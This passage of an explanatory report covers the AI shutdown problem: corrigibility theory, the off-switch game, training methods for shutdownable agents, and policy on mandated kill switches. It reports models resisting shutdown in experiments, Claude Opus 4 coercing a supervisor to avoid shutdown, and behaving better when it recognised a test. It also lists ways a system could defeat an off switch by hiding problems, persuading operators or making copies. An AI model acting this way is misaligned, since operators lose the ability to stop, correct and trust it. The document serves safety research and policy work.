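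They then studied a smaller problem, an agent with a shutdown button. The agent chooses whatever scores highest on a utility function, a formula that gives every outcome a number. The formula should meet five conditions:

- the agent shuts down if somebody presses the button;
- it has no reason to prevent the pressing;
- it has no reason to press the button itself or cause someone else to;
- it builds other agents only if they also obey shutdown commands;
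- otherwise it does its normal job.

The obvious approach, giving an agent points for shutting down, can give it a reason to prevent or provoke shutdown. If normal work is worth 100 points and shutdown is worth 50, the agent gains by keeping people away from the button. If shutdown is worth 150, it gains by getting someone to press the button, perhaps by deliberately doing something alarming. Goldstein and Robinson nevertheless defend agents that seek shutdown in *Shutdown-seeking AI* (2024). They argue that such an agent would be a kind of tripwire, because it would switch itself off if it ever escaped control, and that the risk of manipulation is less serious than Soares and colleagues feared.

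Setting shutdown at exactly 100 points would work only until circumstances changed. If the agent won a lottery, normal work would become worth more and the incentive to resist would return. Stuart Armstrong, one of the co-authors of *Corrigibility*, therefore proposed a payment that adjusts itself:

payment = (value the agent expects if nobody presses the button) − (value it expects from shutting down if somebody does)

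With this reward added, the agent expects the same total reward whether or not someone presses the button. It still shuts down if someone does, and it will not give up any of its normal work to make a press more or less likely.

Soares and colleagues analysed one version of a design that compensates an agent for whatever goes wrong in a shutdown. One of the two failures they found is that the agent will not give up anything to keep its shutdown behaviour intact. If it writes software to run the cranes on a building site, and making the cranes obey the shutdown button takes an extra minute, it will skip that step because the compensation means it loses nothing when a crane fails to stop.

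The other failure is that the agent gains by arranging its own shutdown whenever it has bad luck. Suppose it gets 10 points if a coin lands heads and none if it lands tails, which is worth 5 points on average. If the agent builds a small arm that presses the button whenever the coin lands tails, the button stays unpressed only when the coin lands heads. The value the agent expects "if nobody presses the button" is then 10, and the compensation gives it the same 10 when the arm does press. If the agent could not reach the button, it might do damage to make somebody else press it.

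Penalties for deception or for blocking the button did not satisfy them either, because the agent would still have a reason to look for forms of interference that the penalties did not cover. They concluded that no known proposal met all five conditions. They also found it hard to define "shut down" for an agent halfway through constructing a building, which is again the problem of the safe state.

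### The off-switch game

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues modeled a robot that tries to do what a person wants without knowing exactly what that is. If the person reaches for the off switch, the robot treats this as evidence that its plan may be wrong.

Suppose the freight firm's agent is considering sending a large shipment through a different port. It estimates an 80% chance that the change would gain the firm $10,000 and a 20% chance that it would lose the firm $20,000. A dispatcher knows whether it would gain or lose money. The agent can act without asking, switch itself off, or propose the plan and let the dispatcher approve or stop it. The table gives the results in thousands of dollars, where e is the chance that the dispatcher makes the wrong decision.

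| Choice | Average if the plan is good (80%) | Average if the plan is bad (20%) | Expected value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Act without asking | 10 | −20 | 4 |
| Switch itself off | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Defer to a perfect dispatcher | 10 | 0 | 8 |
| Defer to a dispatcher who errs | 10 × (1 − e) | −20 × e | 8 − 12e |

Acting without asking is worth 0.8 × 10 − 0.2 × 20 = 4. Deferring to a perfect dispatcher, who stops only the bad plans, is worth 0.8 × 10 = 8. If the dispatcher misjudges each plan, good or bad, with probability e, deferring is worth 0.8 × 10 × (1 − e) − 0.2 × 20 × e = 8 − 12e, which is more than 4 only if e is below one third. Deferring is therefore still better than acting without asking when the dispatcher is wrong a quarter of the time (it is worth 5), but not when the dispatcher decides by tossing a coin (it is worth 2).

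In general, an agent never loses by deferring to a person who always decides correctly, and it gains if it thinks its plan might be either good or bad, so it needs no extra reward for accepting the switch. This incentive comes from the agent's uncertainty, so it shrinks as the agent becomes more confident and disappears if the agent is certain. If the chance of a loss in the example fell from 20% to 1%, acting would be worth 9.7 and deferring 9.9 − 10.1e, and the agent would defer only to a dispatcher who erred less than about 2% of the time.

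A robot should not always let a person decide whether to switch it off. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues say it would be irresponsible for a self-driving car taking a toddler to preschool to show the child a big red off switch. They also assume that people make fewer mistakes when more is at stake, so a fixed error rate like the one above is a simplification. *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of the Off-Switch Game* (2017) later gave the robot's best choice for any pattern of beliefs and human error.

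### When the person or the program is wrong

*Off-Switching Not Guaranteed* (Neth, 2025) shows that even a small chance of a misleading answer can give an AI reason to act without asking. In its example, an assistant called Rob can book Alice a hotel. The booking could be worth anything from −10 to 90 to her, and Rob treats every value in that range as equally likely. Booking without asking is worth 40 on average, and asking is worth 40.5 if her answer always reflects what she wants. Rob does better by booking without asking if there is more than about a 1.2% chance that her answer misrepresents what she wants, and people mishear, lie and change their minds more often than that.

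It could be sensible for Rob to ignore a doubtful answer about a hotel. But Rob's decision depends on its starting beliefs, and if those are badly wrong, its confidence will be misplaced. The off-switch game was attractive because designers would not have to specify a person's wishes perfectly. Neth points out that they would instead have to get the starting beliefs right, which is presumably just as hard. In his larger example, an agent has a plan to halt climate change that would permanently turn the sky orange. If the agent were confident enough, it might proceed without asking.

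Neth also questions whether the agent would value an answer. The proof assumes that the agent weighs outcomes by their probability and is certain that it will update its beliefs correctly. Perfect updating requires too much computation for any realistic machine, and an agent that doubts its own updating can have reason to refuse even free information. An agent that gives extra weight to the worst case, as many people might want a cautious machine to do, can also have reason to refuse it.

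A programming error causes more direct trouble. *Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework* (Carey, 2017) describes a game in which a robot has a 10% chance of using a formula with a plus sign where there should be a minus. In half of those cases, the error makes a disastrous action look attractive, and the person loses 50 points. This 5% chance of disaster means an average loss of 2.5 points, more than the 2 points the person can gain at best. Adding a shutdown instruction does not help if the robot decides for itself whether to obey, because it uses the same faulty formula to decide.

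Carey then considers a robot that programmers have hard-coded to shut down on command. The person can now expect to gain 0.9 points, but the loss returns if the robot finds a way to avoid the situations in which the button works. Carey therefore recommends looking for systems whose shutdown depends on one small, verified piece of code, so that mistakes elsewhere in the program don't prevent it. Any design fails if its builders make enough errors, but a shutdown switch is meant for use when something else has already gone wrong, so it should depend on as little else as possible.

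### Training agents not to favour a longer run

In *The shutdown problem* (2024), the philosopher Elliott Thornley proves three theorems about why useful agents tend to violate conditions like those in *Corrigibility*, excluding only the one about building other agents. His first theorem, as Thorstad sets it out, covers agents whose preferences are consistent in certain ordinary ways and who do not care about tampering with the shutdown button for its own sake. Such an agent will reliably prevent the button from being pressed if it prefers what it expects after staying on to what it expects after shutting down, and will press the button itself if it has the opposite preference. The theorems suggest that agents will often prevent or cause the pressing even when they must give up something to do so.

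Thorstad replies that preferences can change when someone makes a request. His dog would rather eat what it finds on a walk, but drops it when told to. An agent might similarly prefer to keep working until a person asks it to stop, either because the request is evidence that something is wrong or because the agent gives weight to what people ask. This is a fair reply about catastrophes, which are Thorstad's subject, since an emphatic warning should persuade any agent that cares about people at all. It is less reassuring for the freight firm, because an agent can do millions of dollars of damage without threatening humanity, and Thorstad grants that critics of the shutdown argument are unlikely to deny that some future systems will resist in some situations.

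Thornley's solution is to train agents to have no preference between runs of different lengths. This differs from the exact balance Armstrong proposes. Someone who thinks two jobs are equally good will take whichever offers an extra $10, but for someone who cannot rank a career in music against one in law, an extra $10 will not decide the choice. An agent that, like the second person, cannot rank its options could still choose the best way to spend a run of any given length. *Towards shutdownable agents via stochastic choice* argues that such an agent would not use resources to change the run's length, and so would not use them to resist shutdown.

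*Towards Shutdownable Agents via Stochastic Choice* (Thornley et al.) reports initial success in training simple agents that move around a grid. The training method gives an agent less reward each time it repeats a run of the same length, so it learns to vary the length at random. Researchers score the result with a measure called neutrality. For two possible lengths, neutrality is 1 if the agent chooses each half the time and about 0.47 if it chooses one of them 90% of the time.

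In April 2026 Cullen, Garland and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Shutdownable Agents*, extended the method to two small language models, Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B. In a setting unlike their training, the models could pay a cost to influence when a shutdown happened. *Towards Shutdownable Agents* gives these results:

| Model | Average probability of influencing the shutdown | Share of prompts where influencing it was the likeliest choice |
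|---|---|---|
| Qwen, ordinary training | 0.62 | 0.59 |
| Qwen, new training | 0.30 | 0.01 |
| Llama, ordinary training | 0.42 | 0.53 |
| Llama, new training | 0.23 | 0.00 |

The improvement is large and carried over to a task the models had not been trained on. A 30% chance of interference would still be far too high for an agent with access to a payment system. Results from models this small also may not hold for models that run a laboratory's research.

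Thorstad also objects that neutrality would make an agent less useful. Suppose an agent can choose between a short run, in which it would complete two deliveries, and a long run, in which it would complete ten. An ordinary agent would choose the long run, while a neutral one would choose each half the time and complete six deliveries on average. The simple agents scored well on usefulness because the measure compares an agent only with others whose runs were equally long. An operator could often avoid the loss by setting the run's length, but that would be harder with a robot that has to do something to keep going, such as charge its battery.

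### What current models did in experiments

In 2025, Jeremy Schlatter and two colleagues at Palisade Research, a nonprofit that studies dangerous abilities in AI, gave thirteen leading models a list of math problems. Partway through, the model received a notice that requesting the next problem would shut it down. The researchers counted a model as resisting if it still managed to answer more problems. According to Thorstad, the three most capable models, OpenAI's o3 and GPT-5 and xAI's Grok 4, resisted in 88% to 95% of runs.

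Nobody had yet told those models to allow the shutdown. Thorstad reports that when the user's message did so, the rate fell to 0% for GPT-5 and 2% for o3, but only to 72% for Grok 4. Grok 4's rate fell to 67% when it was also told to comply even if its task was unfinished, and to 2% when it was told that shutdown took priority over every other instruction.

Google DeepMind's *Self-preservation or Instruction Ambiguity?* had already offered an innocent explanation in July 2025. It examined Gemini 2.5 Pro's written reasoning in Palisade's setting and found that the model was mistakenly trying to finish what it took to be its main task. The model stopped resisting once the prompt said that complying with shutdown came first. Thorstad adds that three leading models also stopped resisting when the researchers told them that a more capable system would replace them. A model acting to preserve itself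 should have resisted more when told this.

Palisade accepted that ambiguity might play a part but said it "can't be the whole explanation", according to Live Science's *AI models refuse to shut themselves down when prompted*. Stricter wording mostly reduced resistance but did not end it. Live Science reports that Grok 4's rate rose from 93% to 97% under the stricter wording, which seems to contradict Thorstad's figure of 2%. The two figures probably come from different versions of the test, since Thorstad's is for an instruction in the user's message and developers can also put instructions in the system prompt. If so, Grok 4's resistance depended largely on where the instruction appeared.

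DeepMind's explanation fits most of the evidence better than a survival drive does, but it is less reassuring than it sounds. A model that keeps working because it gives too much weight to its task is still behaving as the coffee argument predicts, since that argument doesn't depend on a survival drive. An operator in an emergency also may not have time to find the wording that makes the model stop. A developer could at least agree on a standard stop instruction beforehand and test it in many settings.

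In May 2025, Anthropic's system card for Claude 4 (a system card is a developer's published report on a model's abilities and risks) drew attention to another test. Fictional emails let the model infer that a supervisor planned to shut it down at 5 pm, and it tried to coerce him into cancelling the shutdown. Lynch and colleagues at Anthropic later found that Claude Opus 4 attempted coercion in about 55% of the runs in which it concluded in writing that the scenario was real, and in 6.5% of those in which it concluded that the scenario was a test. A model that behaves better when it recognises a test could therefore pass a safety test and still be unsafe.

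All of these models are more than a year old, and the Palisade rates come from a single kind of task in which resisting harmed nobody. Researchers are now building broader measures. *Instrumental Choices* (May 2026) sets out to measure how readily language-model agents engage in this general kind of behaviour. *ShutdownMod* (October 2026) proposes a way to turn any record of an agent's work into a shutdown test, so researchers could test a coding agent on coding and a booking agent on bookings.

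### When the operator's switch depends on the model

The technician can shut down the freight agent by cutting the power to its machine, even if the agent is not corrigible, as long as the model runs only on known machines and somebody is watching it and willing to act. A system could undermine each of those conditions.

| What the system can do | How the stop fails | Protection that does not rely on the model |
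|---|---|---|
| Hide a problem | Nobody knows there is a reason to stop it | Logs that the system cannot alter |
| Persuade the people in charge | They decide to let it run | A second person who decides from the logs without consulting the system |
| Affect the infrastructure | The command does not reach every machine | Shutdown controls on separate machines to which the system has no access |
| Exist elsewhere | The original stops and a copy continues | Limits on how quickly data can leave the machines that hold the weights |

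An agent can hide a problem without intending to deceive anyone. If the hospital's agent writes the weekly summary of its own errors and leaves out awkward cases, the pharmacist in charge may never learn of the worst ones. A separate program could count the errors instead.

Persuasion is harder to guard against, since operators have good reasons to ask an agent what it is doing. A night dispatcher who asks why the agent has cancelled forty bookings may get a convincing but wrong explanation. The firm could require dispatchers to pause the agent before reading its explanation.

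Access to the infrastructure will probably become the most difficult of the four for the developers themselves. As agents take over more of a laboratory's work, a switch is no longer fully outside the model if the model can edit the program behind it. The administrator accounts that OpenAI's agents created in July gave them the kind of access that could put a switch at risk, though the agents did not use it to prevent a shutdown. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* raises the related question of how to prevent a misaligned AI from using a government's off switch to shut down other AI systems.

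Copies running elsewhere complicate a shutdown whether or not the model made them, but a corrigible copy would at least obey a shutdown instruction that reached it. Sienicki and Sienicki distinguish stopping a component from stopping the process it belongs to. If the freight agent has handed half of its work to agents at other companies, those agents will keep running after its power is cut. Soares and colleagues' fourth criterion for corrigibility would help here, because an agent that met it would have made sure those other agents could be stopped too.

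### Whether a law could require corrigibility

If Congress required every advanced model to be corrigible, meaning that it accepts correction and shutdown, a company could not prove that it had complied. Officials could rarely prove a violation until a model resisted a real attempt to shut it down.

Legislators would first have to choose a definition, and researchers use different ones. Soares and colleagues include honesty and the repair of broken safety measures. Thornley requires that an agent never cause its own shutdown. Thorstad drops that condition because he sees no harm in a system that encourages people to stop it when it is about to cause a catastrophe. Legislators would also have to specify whose instructions count, as the example of the toddler in the car shows, because a model that shuts down for anyone who asks would be easy to sabotage.

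Testing also can't rule out rare resistance. If a developer runs 1,000 shutdown tests and the model complies every time, the true rate of resistance could still be as high as about 0.3% (at 95% confidence). At that rate, a company that stops its agents 10,000 times a day could see up to about 30 refusals a day. Showing that the rate is below one in a million would take about three million tests with no resistance, and even those would be weak evidence about a model that behaves differently when it recognises a test.

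A law could still impose useful requirements that an inspector can check. Developers could have to run several kinds of shutdown test before release and after major updates, use the same stop instruction that their staff would use, and publish how often the system resisted, along with the exact wording of the tests. Because the results depend heavily on wording, independent testers should be able to choose some of the prompts without telling the developer. Companies would then gain less from training a model only to pass last year's test.

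The law could also require reasonable steps and let the details change with the science. The American rule that Knight Capital broke required controls "reasonably designed" to block bad orders, without naming a particular program. If a training method like Thornley's proved reliable in large models, a developer that ignored it would find it harder to argue that its own steps were reasonable. Requiring that method now would be premature, because the rate of interference was 30% in one small model and how much the method would reduce performance in large ones is unknown.

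For now, the stronger legal duty is to keep the switch independent of the model. An inspector can check whether an agent has the password to the shutdown controls, whether it can alter its own logs and whether the stop works without any action by the model. The AI Kill Switch Act would make interference with a shutdown a reportable incident, which fits this approach because no one has to establish what the model was trying to do.

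How much access a model gets could then depend on its test results. A model that resists shutdown in 2% of tests might be acceptable for drafting letters on a computer without internet access, but it should not be allowed to administer the data centre it runs in.

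## Whether mandates improve design or produce only paperwork

A company could respond to a shutdown mandate by having its engineers rebuild its systems, or by having its lawyers write a policy describing the systems it already has. Supporters of mandates expect more rebuilding and critics expect more paperwork, and both have happened in other industries.

### What a company would have to prepare

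A company that takes a mandate seriously has to prepare long before an emergency. It has to list every host that runs its model and put the stop controls on machines the model cannot reach. Somebody needs the authority to order a stop at any hour, and customers who can't do without the model need a fallback. The company then has to rehearse all of this, because the first attempt will probably go wrong.

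Lieu (2026) argues in *AI is already too powerful* that "emergencies are the wrong time to invent procedure". His example is the June order against Anthropic, when the government had prepared no option between doing nothing and a shutdown felt worldwide. *An AI 'Kill Switch'*, by ControlAI, an advocacy group that supports his bill, describes a developer that notices a serious problem in another company's system and needs hours or days to reach the right people. An emergency phone number for each developer would fix much of that delay at almost no cost.

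Companies have had good advice of this kind for years, but it evidently hasn't led all of them to prepare. *From Crisis to Control* (Neilon, 2024) described a response plan with agreed triggers and a playbook that gives each member of staff a role. Nearly two years later, OpenAI's staff did not know whether a training run was supposed to stop.

The AI Kill Switch Act might not require companies to test whether they can shut down their AI systems. The U.S. House of Representatives bill requires a company to "maintain a technical capability" to stop its system, but it does not mention a list of copies, a named decision-maker or a drill, and it leaves fallbacks to the discretion of the Secretary of Homeland Security. The Secretary could perhaps read "maintain" to include testing, just as maintaining a fire extinguisher includes inspecting it, but a company could challenge that reading in court.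 The bill does let the Secretary investigate and demand documents without first issuing a stop order, so an investigator could ask for a company's drill records and find out if it has none.

### Whether companies would do it without a law

Companies that host their own models can already do what the bill lists, as Anthropic showed in June. Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute, a think tank that favours limited government, thinks a mandate could make things worse. He told Reason, in *'AI Kill Switch Act' Won't Stop Rogue AI*, that companies tend to do only what a legal standard requires, which leaves a "false baseline of safety" when they might otherwise have competed to be safer.

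Nolan wrote in September that OpenAI and Anthropic seemed to be competing to show which was more attuned to safety. But in July, before either had disclosed that its models had broken into other companies' systems, Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026) reported that the largest AI companies had weakened key commitments. Bad publicity and both companies' plans to list their shares may therefore explain much of this competition, which could fade. More than 1,100 employees of four leading developers signed a letter asking the government to help build a mechanism for slowing AI development, so they presumably do not expect competition to be enough.

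Thierer's argument is strongest where companies already exceed the legal minimum. They probably do for the systems that serve their customers, but in July OpenAI's research systems did not, and the company had to build Control Room for them afterwards. A legal minimum would probably improve the worst systems, though it might take some of the budget from the best ones.

Existing AI laws have already produced a lot of paperwork. According to the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026), five leading companies published or updated fuller safety frameworks as American and European deadlines approached, but some of these frameworks still lack numerical thresholds, truly independent audits or a clear statement of who decides. The institute supports Lieu's bill, so hostility to regulation does not explain these criticisms. In *Evaluating AI Providers’ Frontier AI Safety Frameworks*,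 Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025) assessed the commitments in 12 such frameworks against 65 criteria, and they note that new laws increasingly rely on these documents. Companies write the frameworks themselves, so they can make compliance easy by promising little.

Lieu's answer to the worry about minimum standards is to let states exceed them. Broadband Breakfast reports that he wants federal rules to be a floor and would reject a bill that made them a ceiling. The Secretary would also have to revisit the shutdown rule every year. Neither measure gives a company a reason to exceed that year's rule, but the rule could become stricter as the technology changes.

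Critics can also point to a voluntary alternative. On 16 October 2026 three federal agencies published ten practices for organisations that train or test highly capable agents. National Law Review's *When the AI Agent Goes Off-Script* says these include drills, outside auditors and mechanisms to terminate agents quickly. The practices also include confirming that shutdown mechanisms work before restarting agents after an incident, according to The Vanguard USA's *NIST, NSA, CISA issue voluntary SI incident practices*. They cover much of the preparation that the bill leaves out, though no company has to follow them. The Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency, one of the three agencies, would also write the rule under Lieu's bill, so it could turn some of its own advice into duties.

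Thierer also worries about innovation. Reason blames years of approvals and paperwork for America's weak commercial drone industry, and Thierer says that drones deliver blood in parts of Africa but can't legally do so in the United States. That is overstated, since a North Carolina hospital group began moving medical samples by drone in 2019 with federal permission. Lieu compares his bill to car crash testing. He says in *‘AI Kill Switch’ bill needs to be passed this year* (Office of Rep. Ted Lieu, 2026) that it would not slow down how companies build their models. The burden does seem much lighter than the one drone operators face, because the bill requires no approval before release. But carmakers have to meet a measurable standard in a crash test, and the bill has no such test.

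Lieu concedes that his bill does not cover open-weight models, which he calls a difficult problem, and Thierer points out that American law does not govern Chinese systems. Supporters can fairly reply that a partial safeguard is better than none. But it would be dangerous if such a law led officials or customers to believe that every powerful model had an off switch.

### A phone lock and an oil-spill plan

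Economists call a rule "technology-forcing" when it requires companies to do something their current products cannot do. California adopted such a rule in August 2014, when it required a kill switch on every smartphone made from July 2015 and sold in the state. The switch is a lock that makes the phone useless to a thief, and the phone has to offer it when the owner first sets it up.

Apple had introduced a lock of this kind in September 2013. Officials later reported that iPhone thefts fell by 40% in San Francisco and 25% in New York over the next 12 months. The law can't have caused that drop, which came before it passed, but the figures suggest that the lock worked. The law probably helped to spread it. San Francisco's district attorney had said in 2013 that American phone networks rejected a Samsung plan to install a similar feature. Google added a lock to Android in March 2015, four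 months before the deadline. But the phone industry had promised in April 2014, while legislators were debating the bill, to offer such tools by the same date, so the threat of a law may have had as much effect as the law itself.

The oil industry met a different rule largely on paper. Since 1990 American law has required offshore drillers to plan for their worst possible spill. BP told regulators that it could recover almost 492,000 barrels of spilled oil a day. Its plan for the Gulf of Mexico, which the regulator approved in 2009, discussed protecting walruses, which do not live there, and listed a wildlife expert who had died in 2005. Other oil companies had nearly identical plans.

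In April 2010 a BP well in the Gulf of Mexico blew out and leaked for 87 days. Government scientists estimated the total at 4.9 million barrels. Skimming boats recovered about 3% of that, or roughly 1,700 barrels a day. BP's figure was for the capacity of its equipment, which no fleet would have reached with oil spread thinly over a rough sea, but the boats recovered less than half of one percent of it.

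The two rules differed in how easy it was to check compliance. Anyone could buy a phone, lock it and see whether it still worked, whereas regulators approved BP's plan by reading it. An AI company's off switch is harder to test than a phone's but much easier to test than an oil-spill plan, because the company can stop a model during normal operations and count what is still running.

### The switch as a target

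The phone industry warned in 2013 that hackers could use a kill switch to disable the phones of police officers and soldiers. In May 2014, criminals with stolen passwords did something similar on a small scale, locking iPhones in Australia and demanding ransoms. An AI off switch would be a more valuable target, since one command could interrupt thousands of businesses. *An ‘AI kill switch’ won’t stop doomsday. It will cause it* (2026), a Washington Examiner article by a group of lawyers and technologists, argues that a mandated switch would create new risks for critical infrastructure and calls instead for rigorous testing, security by design and resilience.

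Much of this risk exists already. A developer's administrators can turn off a hosted model today, and so could a thief with their passwords. Under Lieu's bill, an official would send an order and the company would carry it out, so the government would not get its own switch. The objection is much stronger against plans that add a new means of access. ControlAI wants governments to have kill switches too, perhaps including an international one. According to Axios, the Center for a New American Security proposed in 2024 that AI chips should run only with valid authorisation. A Slashdot discussion of similar chip licences mentions the risk that criminals would attack a badly built one.

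A developer can prevent someone with one stolen password from shutting down its model by requiring two people to approve a full stop. If it names only two people and each has a 90% chance of answering the phone within ten minutes, both will answer 81% of the time. If it names five people and any two can approve the stop, the chance of reaching at least two rises to about 99.95%, so the delay would be small. Both figures assume that the people's absences are unrelated. Ending a single agent's task could still require only one person.

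Politicians could also misuse a switch. Thierer says a government-mandated switch over a communications technology would be extraordinarily dangerous if somebody abused it, and Reason notes that a 2010 proposal for an internet kill switch failed partly because it might have threatened free speech. The Trump administration's dispute with Anthropic lends some support to this concern. A court ruled earlier that the Pentagon's attempt to blacklist the company was probably unlawful retaliation for its speech, according to TechRound, although an appeals court upheld a designation under a different law in September.

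Supporters reply that the government's response under the bill would be graduated, with a shutdown as the last resort. The Secretary would also have to consult other officials and report each order to Congress, and the company could appeal. But the bill would not stop an administration from using export controls again to avoid those steps.

This objection applies to the power to order a stop. Congress could leave that power out, as Kennedy's bill does. The Office of Congressman Ted Lieu cites an AI Policy Institute survey in which 86% of voters supported requiring companies to keep a shutdown capability. The survey result concerns only that requirement, so it does not show that voters want the Secretary of Homeland Security to decide when to use the capability.

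### What a mandate would have added in June and July 2026

Lieu's office says the bill addresses the problems behind both the Fable 5 suspension and the Hugging Face breach, but this is doubtful for Fable 5. The government acted because somebody had found a way around the model's safeguards. The bill covers only more serious incidents, such as those involving heavy damage, concealment or a system pursuing a goal that nobody intended. Officials would probably still have had to use the export rules.

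Anthropic also had a working switch in June. Better preparation might have let it tell groups of customers apart and act sooner than four and a half hours after the letter. Maldonado thinks the government's procedure was the bigger problem. She would have officials show the company the flaw in confidence, set a deadline for fixing it, and escalate only if the fix failed. A mandate on developers would not have supplied that procedure, because it would not bind the government.

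A shutdown switch alone would not have helped during the July attack on Hugging Face, because OpenAI did not yet know that its agents were responsible. Naming a decision-maker might not have changed the 27 June decision to let the test continue. A complete list of running models would have helped with the clean-up, because OpenAI's staff overlooked one version until 29 July.

The voluntary practices published in October fit the July case better than the bill does. They apply to training and testing, which the bill's definition of an incident is meant to exclude. Under them, companies would also share information about near-misses, events that created a foreseeable risk of an incident without becoming one. The unauthorised message board that OpenAI's staff saw in May would probably have counted as a near-miss. If the company had reported it, an outsider might have asked why the tests were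 continuing.

### Benefits that do not need an emergency

Much of the preparation for a shutdown is useful even if the company never orders one, though only a shutdown can end the harm a system is doing. A list of the model's hosts shows whom to contact when its software needs a security fix. A fallback keeps a hospital working when a data centre loses power. Separate passwords for the shutdown controls limit what an intruder can reach.

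Whether a mandate improves design can determine whether it is worth its cost. Suppose preparing for a shutdown costs a company $30 million a year, and each year there is a 2% chance of an emergency in which a prompt stop would prevent $1 billion of harm. The expected benefit is $20 million a year, which is less than the cost. If the same work also saves the company $15 million a year in ordinary outages and repairs, the total benefit rises to $35 million and preparing is worthwhile.

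The company might still not prepare. If it would bear only a tenth of the harm in an emergency, preparation is worth $17 million to it ($2 million plus $15 million), well below the $30 million cost. A mandate would be useful in such a case because the company's interest conflicts with the public's.

Mark Beall of the AI Policy Network, which supports the bill, says that developers with good controls will release products faster and win customers from their competitors. If he is right about most companies, they have a commercial reason to prepare and the law is less necessary. Maldonado, who sees the costs more clearly, expects careful customers to respond to the June suspension by splitting their work between suppliers, which she calls a tax on productivity. Splitting work also gives customers the kind of fallback that supporters of mandates want them to have.

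### Telling a working switch from a paper one

A realistic drill is the best way to find out whether a shutdown switch works. No leading developer appears to have published the results of an unannounced drill in which it tried to stop every copy of a model. Guidelight AI Standards, an organisation that promotes safe practices, examined what five developers had made public about containing a model that tries to escape human control. Assodigitale's *Studio* (2026) reports that Guidelight found few emergency protocols. OpenAI scored highest, with 3 out of 5, mainly because it had suspended work after incidents. Anthropic and Meta came last. Guidelight used only public documents, so a company with a good private plan could score badly. OpenAI says it has used its process for restricting a model or taking it offline.

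Companies have published tests of their monitoring. Anthropic tested its monitoring software on 40 simulated attacks, ten times each. Axios reports that the software never caught 20 of the attacks and caught only eight every time. Those results are poor, but outsiders learn far more from them than from a statement that monitoring exists. A shutdown drill could produce equally useful figures.

Suppose a company has 5,000 instances of a model on record. It runs 4,000 itself, one partner runs 850 and a second partner runs 150. The company plans to retire the model next month, so most customers have already moved off it and a drill will do little harm. An outside observer schedules the shutdown order for 2 am on a Sunday without telling the staff on duty.

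| Measure | How the observer tests it | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Time to stop | Starts the clock when staff receive the order and checks the chips as well as the gateway | 10 minutes for 4,850 instances, 9 hours for the second partner's 150 |
| Share of known copies reached | Compares the stopped instances with the inventory | 97% after 10 minutes |
| Independence from the model | Leaves out instances that stopped only because an agent obeyed a message | 89% after 10 minutes |
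| Dependent services kept safe | Asks each essential customer whether its fallback worked | 57 of 60 |
| Restoration | Restarts the model and compares its version and settings with the originals | Running again in 3 hours, but one region has an old safety setting |

The company would probably announce that it had stopped 97% of its instances in ten minutes. That would be good enough for withdrawing a product with a minor fault, but it fails as a test of stopping a dangerous model. The 4,850 instances ran for at most 808 instance-hours after the order (4,850 × 10 minutes), while the second partner's 150 ran for 1,350 (150 × 9 hours). The 3% that the company missed therefore account for about 63% of the instance-hours after the order.

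Halving the ten minutes would save about 400 instance-hours. Reaching the second partner within an hour would save 1,200 and might need only a current phone number. A company that judged itself by the 97% would probably work on the ten minutes first, because its own engineers control that part.

The 400 instances that stopped in the drill because their agents obeyed a message might have kept running if the agents had been the problem. Three essential customers had no working fallback, which matters a great deal more if they were clinics than if they were call centres. Restarting the model with the old safety setting would have left it less safe than it was before the drill.

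It isn't clear whether the AI Kill Switch Act would count the second partner's copies, since it requires a company to be able to stop its own technology but doesn't mention copies on other companies' machines. If it did count them, the bill's 30-day exception for technical defects would give a company that found faults in a drill time to repair them without a fine.

Companies would still learn to pass the drill. They might keep extra staff on duty in the month they expect one, or leave an awkward partner off the inventory. The observer should therefore choose the date and search customers' contracts for unlisted copies. The public might never see the results, because the bill exempts non-public information in companies' submissions from freedom of information requests. Congress could require companies to publish the five results and keep the details of the controls secret. In this example,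 the company should repair what failed and repeat the drill within 30 days, on a date that the observer again keeps from the staff.
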